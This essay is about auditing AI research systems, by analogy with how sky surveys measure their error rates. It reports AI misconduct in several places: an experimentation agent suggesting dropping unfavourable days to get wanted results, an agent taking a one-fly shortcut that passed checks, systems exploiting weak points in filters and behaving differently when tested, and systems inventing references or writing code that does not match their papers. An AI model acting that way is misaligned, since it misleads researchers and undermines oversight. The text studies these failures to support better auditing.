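AI systems have had some of their greatest successes on problems where other people can check the answer. Taylor (2026) points out in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that in August 2026 an OpenAI system produced new mathematical results with proofs that could be independently checked. If a proof is in a formal language, a program can check every step. If that program never accepts an invalid proof, its false positive rate is zero, and by Bayes' rule every proof it accepts is valid, even if the system also produced a million failed attempts. The diffraction analysis at the A-Lab did not guarantee that the results it accepted were correct.

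A proof checker confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement. People must still decide whether the statement means what they intended and whether the result is new. The A-Lab's team misjudged novelty even for compounds the laboratory had successfully made.

Experiments can also confirm a prediction, but much more slowly. Google DeepMind's GNoME project predicted about 380,000 stable crystals in 2023, and outside researchers have made 736 of them (0.2 percent), according to *Jiritsuteki kagaku hakken no jidai*. Nobody has tried to make most of the others, so they can't be counted as errors, but the share of the predictions that are correct remains unknown. The 736 aren't a random sample, because chemists choose what to make based on their interests and the available ingredients.

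### Checkable and open-ended tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rates a task's difficulty by how long people take to finish it. In its original results, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that abilities relevant to AI research were still improving rapidly.

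The models did worse on open-ended work. When asked to design new AI evaluations, they produced none that METR's staff judged useful. They were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit AI's effects on society more than progress in capabilities does. Narayanan reports that their group's study of AI agents doing open-ended research found limits in creativity and judgement, but thinks these could soon disappear.

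Models probably do better on checkable tasks partly because of reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. This method needs a score for every attempt. A program can score code and mathematics, but it may take years to find out whether a research question was worth asking.

Training AI systems on research tasks with checkable answers resembles training on simulations in some ways. In both cases, developers train a model where correct labels are plentiful and use it where they are scarce, and a test set drawn from the training tasks can't reveal how the two settings differ. But checkable tasks are often real problems, such as proving theorems and fixing software faults. A closer comparison may be training on supernovae confirmed by their spectra, which are real events but mostly bright and nearby. Similarly,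 a model gets the most practice on the kinds of research that a program can score.

Language models also have an advantage that most of the astronomical classifiers lacked. Before any reinforcement learning, they train on a very wide range of human writing, including plenty of open-ended research. Zoobot, the Euclid lens finder, seems to have benefited from earlier training in a similar way. Some skills may also carry over directly to open-ended research, which still requires working code and correct algebra.

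The evidence for a training effect is suggestive but indirect. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research group Epoch AI, finds faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, areas that AI companies have targeted with reinforcement learning. A fourth measure, in a set-up that recent training had not focused on, showed no acceleration, but Epoch AI cautions that it had only about a year of earlier data and could easily have missed a change.

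*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmarks with figures from inside two AI companies. At a success rate of 80 percent, the task lengths estimated from benchmarks were 33 times those OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times those Google found. How easily results can be checked is only one possible explanation for the gap. Work inside a company also depends on unwritten knowledge and unfinished code, and the benchmark figures were extrapolations.

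Open-ended tasks may also be harder, or their human graders may be stricter. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could train copies of one model with different amounts of practice on checkable tasks, then have experts grade the copies' open-ended research without knowing which copy produced it. If more practice raised the checkable scores but not the experts' grades, the training tasks would be a poor substitute for open-ended research. If both rose, the comparison with simulations would be much weaker.

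## Using survey audits to oversee AI research systems

Chemists found the A-Lab's errors by re-examining its compounds one at a time, after publication. A group that receives hundreds of claims from an AI research system can't check each one that closely, so it needs to know how many to distrust. Survey astronomers handle the same problem by measuring error rates. Each of their audits has a possible counterpart in AI research, but some of these counterparts are still supported only by analogy.

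| Survey audit | Counterpart | What it measures | Tried on AI research systems? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection | Problems with known answers, placed among real assignments | Completeness | As separate tests, but apparently not hidden among real work |
| Signal-free data | Shuffled or random datasets, where any finding is false | False positive rate | Yes, on a small scale |
| Inspection of rejected items | Re-examination of a random sample of discarded results | Missed findings | Apparently not |
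| Independent follow-up | Confirmation on data the system never saw | Purity | In individual cases |
| Separate results for each class of event | Separate error rates for each kind of claim | Which claims deserve trust | Yes |

### A thousand hypotheses

Suppose an AI research system tests 1,000 hypotheses, of which 1 percent are true. It accepts 90 percent of the true ones and 5 percent of the false ones.

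| | True | False | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 9 | 49.5 | 58.5 |
| Rejected | 1 | 940.5 | 941.5 |

By Bayes' rule, about 15 percent of the system's findings are right. Detecting more of the true hypotheses would hardly help, since accepting all ten would raise the figure only to 17 percent. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.5 percent would leave about five false findings and raise purity to 65 percent. The 5 percent rate in the example is the usual threshold for statistical significance, so a system could follow standard practice on every test and still produce mostly false findings.

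Purity would be 67 percent if 10 percent of the hypotheses were true, and under 2 percent if only 0.1 percent were.

Astronomers can estimate prevalence from a random sample of the sky, but nobody has a list of all the hypotheses a system might test. A group can instead work backwards from the system's findings. If 15 percent of a random sample of findings hold up on follow-up, and audits have measured the false-positive and false-negative rates, Bayes' rule gives a prevalence of about 1 percent.

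### Problems with known answers

A laboratory can use an unpublished result as a planted problem for an AI research system, because it already knows the answer. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) describe a system of the same name that runs for up to 12 hours and on average writes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. They gave it measurements from an experiment on how cooling protects the brains of mice, before the experimenters had published their analysis. Kosmos picked out the same group of chemical reactions as the experimenters had, and nine of its top 15 molecules were also on their list. It also ruled out an alternative explanation, but the data couldn't justify doing so because they recorded the amounts of each molecule at a single moment.

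This kind of test uses real data, and the system can't have memorised the answer. It takes little more work than the run itself. But the Kosmos team presented seven selected discoveries, three of which reproduced existing findings, and completeness can't be measured from a selection of successes.

*DISCERN* (2026) planted misleading patterns and faulty tools in real public datasets, then scored AI agents at three levels of research work. Agents earned perfect scores in 60.8 percent of evaluations when judging the data, 34.2 percent when verifying an analysis, and 0.6 percent when proposing and revising hypotheses. A perfect score is a demanding standard, so the last figure doesn't mean that nearly all the hypotheses were worthless. Agents also lost points for rejecting sound data, an error that a test that used only faulty datasets would miss.

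An audit could go a step further, as LIGO did with its blind injections, and hide the planted problems among real assignments. The people who vet the results wouldn't know which problems were planted either, so the audit would test their vetting too. If the true completeness is around 80 percent, fifty planted problems would measure it to within about 11 percentage points. Each planted problem requires a full run, time to build it, and reviewers' time on a result with no scientific value.

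Developers can also train systems on problems of this kind. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) found that current agents lack reliable statistical reasoning, and that reinforcement learning on synthetic hypothesis tests with verified answers improved it substantially. Once a system has trained on such problems, an auditor needs different ones, preferably from a different generator. Otherwise the audit has the same weakness as testing a supernova classifier on simulations from the simulator used to train it.

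### Shuffled data

In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) tested an AI agent on data with the signal removed. They took 11 datasets from published research, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether football players with darker skin receive more red cards. They then shuffled every column independently, which keeps the values but destroys any relationship between columns. The agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, analysed each dataset 100 times shuffled and 100 times intact, and answered on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes).

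The runs also varied things that shouldn't matter, such as the names of the columns or a remark in the question that the answer was probably yes. An affirmative conclusion had to pass two checks. The average answer on the real data had to be significantly above 50, and the answers on real and shuffled data had to be clearly different. The second check uses the overlap between the two distributions of answers,

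$$\text{OVL} = \int \min\big(f_{\text{real}}(x),\, f_{\text{shuffled}}(x)\big)\,dx$$

which is 0 if they are completely separate and 1 if they are identical. The threshold was 0.2.

Five of the 11 datasets passed both checks. On another five, the agent's average answer was no, so there was no affirmative conclusion to support. The remaining dataset, on whether schools with fewer students per teacher do better, had an average answer of 55.8 but an overlap of 0.28. The averages don't show the danger for an ordinary user, who runs the analysis once, because every dataset had at least one run that gave a yes.

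The agent usually recognised noise, and its average answers to shuffled data were between 7 and 32. When it found a strong relationship in shuffled data, it had either misunderstood statistical significance or tried several tests and relied on the one with the lowest p-value (the probability of a result at least as extreme if there is no real effect). Ten independent tests at the 5 percent level would produce at least one false finding 40 percent of the time. Asking a supervising agent how far to trust the result helped little. Its estimates of how often a repeat analysis would give a more positive answer had a correlation of only 0.34 with the actual frequency on real data and 0.18 on shuffled data.

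Two hundred runs per question is expensive, and Rewolinski and colleagues say that cost limits casual use. But for eight of the datasets, five to ten runs nearly always led to the same classification. Measuring a low false positive rate takes more runs. If 100 runs on noise produce no false findings, the 95 percent upper limit on the rate is about 3 percent, which guarantees a purity of only 23 percent in the example of 1,000 hypotheses. Showing that the rate is below 0.5 percent takes about 600 runs without a false finding.

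Shuffling also removes some of the causes of false findings. If richer districts have both smaller classes and better-prepared students, class size will correlate with test scores even if it has no effect on them. Independent shuffling destroys this correlation, so the audit can't measure how often an agent mistakes it for an effect of class size. Kepler's signal-free data similarly couldn't show how often eclipsing stars were mistaken for planets.

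Other null tests leave the original data intact. In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) audited three of Kosmos's hypotheses about radiation biology by comparing them with results from randomly chosen genes. They judged one finding well supported, one uncertain and one false. The well-supported finding was that the activity of a gene called CDO1 predicted how 16 breast cancer cell lines responded to radiation. About 39 of 10,000 random genes predicted the response at least as well. If Kosmos had found CDO1 by searching thousands of genes for a strong correlation, chance could easily have produced one that strong.

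The "false" verdict is also too strong. It concerned a link between two responses to DNA damage, and 76 percent of random gene sets showed a correlation at least as large as that of Kosmos's genes. But the data covered only four cell lines, which can be ranked in 24 ways. One of those matches a given ranking and another reverses it, so even a perfect correlation would arise by chance about 8 percent of the time. This test could therefore never have supported the hypothesis at the 5 percent level.

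Few AI research systems run such checks on themselves. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that these systems' studies often lack an explicit null and an estimate of variance, which makes noise look like discovery.

### Results the system discarded

A group could estimate what a system misses by having people re-examine a random sample of the hypotheses the system rejected and the analyses it abandoned. The system would have to log everything it tried, which Luo and colleagues already recommend for other reasons.

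The difficulty is the time an audit takes. In the example, the system rejects about 941 hypotheses. If inspectors re-examine 300 of them and find none that are true, they can conclude that fewer than about 1 percent of the rejected hypotheses are true. The system could still have missed nine discoveries, as many as it found. An astronomer can inspect 300 image cutouts in 25 minutes, but re-examining 300 hypotheses at a day each would take more than a working year. Sampling near-misses more heavily would help, provided the system's scores indicate reasonably well which rejections are doubtful.

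A much smaller sample can show why the system discards things. If a tenth of all discards involve a bad practice, such as dropping an analysis because its result was unwelcome, reviewers who read the records of 30 randomly chosen discards have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case.

### Data the system never saw

Retesting findings on new data is the most powerful of these audits when false findings come from chance. Suppose the group retests all 58 findings in the example, with the same error rates as before. About eight of the nine true findings pass, along with two or three of the false ones. Purity rises from 15 to 77 percent, and completeness falls from 90 to 81 percent.

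The gain is much smaller if the new data share a flaw with the old data. If a confounder present in both datasets caused half of the false findings, about 25 would pass again and purity would reach only 24 percent.

The easiest way for the group to get fresh data is to lock away part of the original dataset before the system starts. This leaves the system less data to work with, and the reserved part can be used only once, because if the system sees the outcome and revises its analysis, the data are no longer new to it. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an AI agent that analyses experiments comparing versions of a product. Experimenters wanted positive results, and in some sessions the agent suggested ways to get them, such as removing readings from unfavourable days. The developers' audit now distinguishes exploratory from confirmatory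 analysis.

Locking data away is harder when a language model is the instrument, for example when it labels the texts that a study analyses. Anyone can rerun a released model until the result looks right. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) therefore proposes that researchers commit to an analysis before the model they will use is released.

In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) consider no amount of re-analysis sufficient. They gave two agents the same American health survey and told one to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no relationship. Both succeeded using defensible choices. In the first analysis, 10 extra units of vitamin D were associated with a depression score 0.045 points lower (p = 0.0006). The second found practically no difference (p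 = 0.855).

The two agents' conclusions conflict more than their numbers do. The second agent's 95 percent interval, from 0.050 points lower to 0.060 points higher per 10 units, includes the first agent's estimate. Still, someone who read only one of the reports would get a definite and possibly wrong impression. Fa and Culjak conclude that claims of this kind should count as hypotheses until an experiment has tested them. They also want agents to try to refute each claim, because agents can run analyses with so little effort that the old excuse for skipping such checks no longer applies.

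### Separate error rates for separate claims

Mitchener and colleagues asked scientists to check 102 statements from three Kosmos reports, and the scientists found 79.4 percent of them accurate. The rate was 85.5 percent for statements about data analysis, 82.1 percent for statements from the literature and 57.9 percent for interpretations that combined the two. These percentages imply that 11 of 19 interpretations were accurate, which gives a 95 percent interval from 36 to 77 percent. New scientific ideas are mostly interpretations, so the overall rate overstates their reliability.

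*ScientistOne* (2026) compares five AI research systems on four kinds of error, using 15 papers from each:

| System | Scores reproduced | Papers breaking the task's rules | Invented references | Code matching the described method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
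| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

ScientistOne ranked first in an audit designed by its own developers, so that result needs outside confirmation. The results for the other systems are still informative. The AI Scientist v2 invented no references, but in two-thirds of its papers the code did not do what the text described. A reviewer who checked only the references would have rated it among the best. References are also the easiest item to check, while comparing code with a description requires someone to read both.

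Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, measured how often an accepted claim fails to match the source, code or experiment behind it. Their own system's rate was 3.6 to 16.7 percent, depending on the task and type of evidence. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends finer distinctions, including whether a finding comes from one laboratory or several and whether a conclusion is the AI system's own.

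The A-Lab showed that novelty needs its own test. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (Ning, Zhong et al., 2026) tests for it by giving similar agents the original system's starting information and the web pages it found, but not its new measurements. If these agents reach the same result, the original run's experiments weren't needed to find it. None of 96 attempts on two small datasets recovered the result, which put the upper limit on the recovery rate at 4.7 percent. This shows that the result was hard to reach from the information supplied, though a specialist might still know it from elsewhere.

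### Where the analogy breaks down

Unlike the sky that a survey observes, AI models often recognise tests and may behave differently in them. Planted problems would be harder to spot if they were made from a group's own old data in its usual format. Checking finished work avoids much of the difficulty, because the system did that work as an ordinary assignment. A related problem can arise even when the system is unaware of being tested. The researcher kevinbdsouza notes in *Keeping AI Scientist Agents Pointed at Reality* that a system that generates many candidates and keeps those that pass a filter will tend to find the filter's weak points. Auditors can limit this by keeping their results out of the system's training and changing the tests regularly.

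Research claims also vary far more than detections in a sky survey. Astronomers can score seven million sources on one scale, but a false positive rate measured on gene expression claims may be a poor guide to claims in metallurgy. However, much of research consists of similar small steps, such as significance tests, citations and runs of code, which are numerous enough to have meaningful error rates. A rare, major claim needs individual scrutiny, like the six months that the LIGO and Virgo collaborations spent on their planted signal.

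Planted problems, such as injected supernovae, test only for errors that somebody has thought of. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a computational biology laboratory whose staff asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off, by averaging each fly's speed and then averaging over the flies. The agent instead used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be typical, so the answer fell within the permitted tolerance and the agent passed. The staff discovered the shortcut only when they read the steps. A specialist who reads a random sample of ordinary work in full can find such errors even if nobody anticipated them.

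### Reviewers' time

Reading agents' messages in full is slow. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents.

Theoretical computer scientists are already short of reviewing time. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of their main conferences, received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years. In *Explaining the New Policies*, the organisers of the 2027 meeting wrote that they expected 1,200 to 1,600, and feared many more without new rules. They also wrote that AI tools let people solve important open problems without understanding them. They limited each author to five papers and made submissions public, with authors' names. The list of submissions still reached 1,665 papers, about 17 for each of the 99 committee members.

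Every submission also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the work. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. Watching all the videos would take roughly 700 hours. The rule moves some of the work from reviewers to authors, who have to show that they understand what they submit.

Machine learning is also short of reviewers. ICLR, one of the field's largest conferences, reports that about 20 percent of its 2026 submissions had no author who was also a reviewer. AI may not account for all of the growth in submissions, but an audit that needs many hours from experts will have to compete for their time.

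AI systems could do the auditing, and STOC allows reviewers to use language models, but their error rates also need measuring. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) used an astronomical dataset to test whether AI auditors could find errors in research claims. Only three of six noticed that a report gave the coverage in one colour filter as 58.7 percent when the true figure was 44.3 percent. In another case, all three auditors missed the removal of a warning that the same data had been used both to choose and to evaluate a model.

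If each auditor independently caught half of the errors, three would together catch 88 percent. Extra auditors with the same blind spot would catch nothing new, and kevinbdsouza warns that AI reviewers trained on similar data may agree on a weak claim. People can use AI auditors to decide what to read first, but they should also read a random sample of what the auditors passed.

### Auditing a computer-checked proof

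An audit of a computer-checked proof has to test whether the formal statement means what its authors say it means, and signal-free data would be pointless for that.

A statement such as "Every object with properties A and B also has property C" is trivially true if no object has both A and B. An auditor can guard against this by requiring a second proof that such an object exists. Proving some well-known facts from the same definitions also helps, since a wrong definition will often make one of them fail. The auditor can also show the formal statement to mathematicians who haven't read the paper, ask them to put it into words, and compare their wording with the published claim.

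An organiser could use injection to measure how well this works, slightly altering some statements, for instance by dropping a condition, and counting how many of these the mathematicians catch. This is an argument by analogy, but the audit should be feasible because a statement and its definitions are usually much shorter than the proof. STOC would still have its main burden of judging whether results are important and whether their authors can explain them.

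### Human oversight

Passi and Singh argue that putting a person "in the loop" achieves little by itself. In their account, effective oversight requires knowledge of what the system can do, observation of its work, control over its behaviour and intervention in time to prevent harm. They think builders offer pause buttons and approval prompts but neglect knowledge and observation, so users take the blame for failures they couldn't have foreseen.

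Passi and Singh want builders to let users trace any part of a result back to the steps that produced it. They also want organisations that deploy agents to secure access to logs and independent review, and to give named people the time and authority to stop a run or demand a new one. Error rates from an audit would supply some of the knowledge they ask for, but an audit after the fact doesn't let anyone control a run in progress. Their evidence comes mainly from close observation of laboratory work, so it shows how failures happen but not how often.

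Héloïse Stevance, an Oxford astrophysicist who builds software for sky surveys, accepts that astronomers must delegate work to software, since comparing one night's images from the ATLAS survey by eye would take a year. Stevance's *Computers can help us to do science, but they can’t understand it* (January 2026) sets out three principles: a model counts as open only if its training data are open, scientists should use the simplest tool that works, and they should be sceptical of what they don't understand. On this view, a low error rate is not enough, because science aims to understand nature and AI "can't understand it for me".

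Stevance also asks what happens to a project when a company withdraws or changes the model it relies on. In *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026), for example, a hypothesis-testing agent had a target false positive rate of 10 percent. Its estimated rate was 8.2 percent with one Claude model and 78 percent with another, smaller one. In the example of 1,000 hypotheses, that change would cut purity from 10 percent to about 1 percent. Both models are old, but an audit of any system applies only to the version tested.

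The same example bears on the strongest argument for doing without audits, which is that error control can be built into the method. Fa and Culjak describe POPPER, a system that tests a hypothesis repeatedly and converts each p-value into an e-value, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when there is no real effect. The system can multiply e-values from successive tests, and if there is no real effect, the chance that the product ever reaches 10 is at most 10 percent. E-values of 2, 3 and 2 would give 12, enough to accept the hypothesis at that level. But the guarantee requires every p-value to be valid, and an agent that chooses the wrong test or hides failed attempts breaks it. Running the system on shuffled data can show whether the error rate stays within the limit in practice.

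Fa and Culjak expect the problem to be temporary, because AI systems with automated laboratories will be able to run the decisive experiments themselves. But the A-Lab could already make and measure its own samples, and its errors came from interpreting the measurements.
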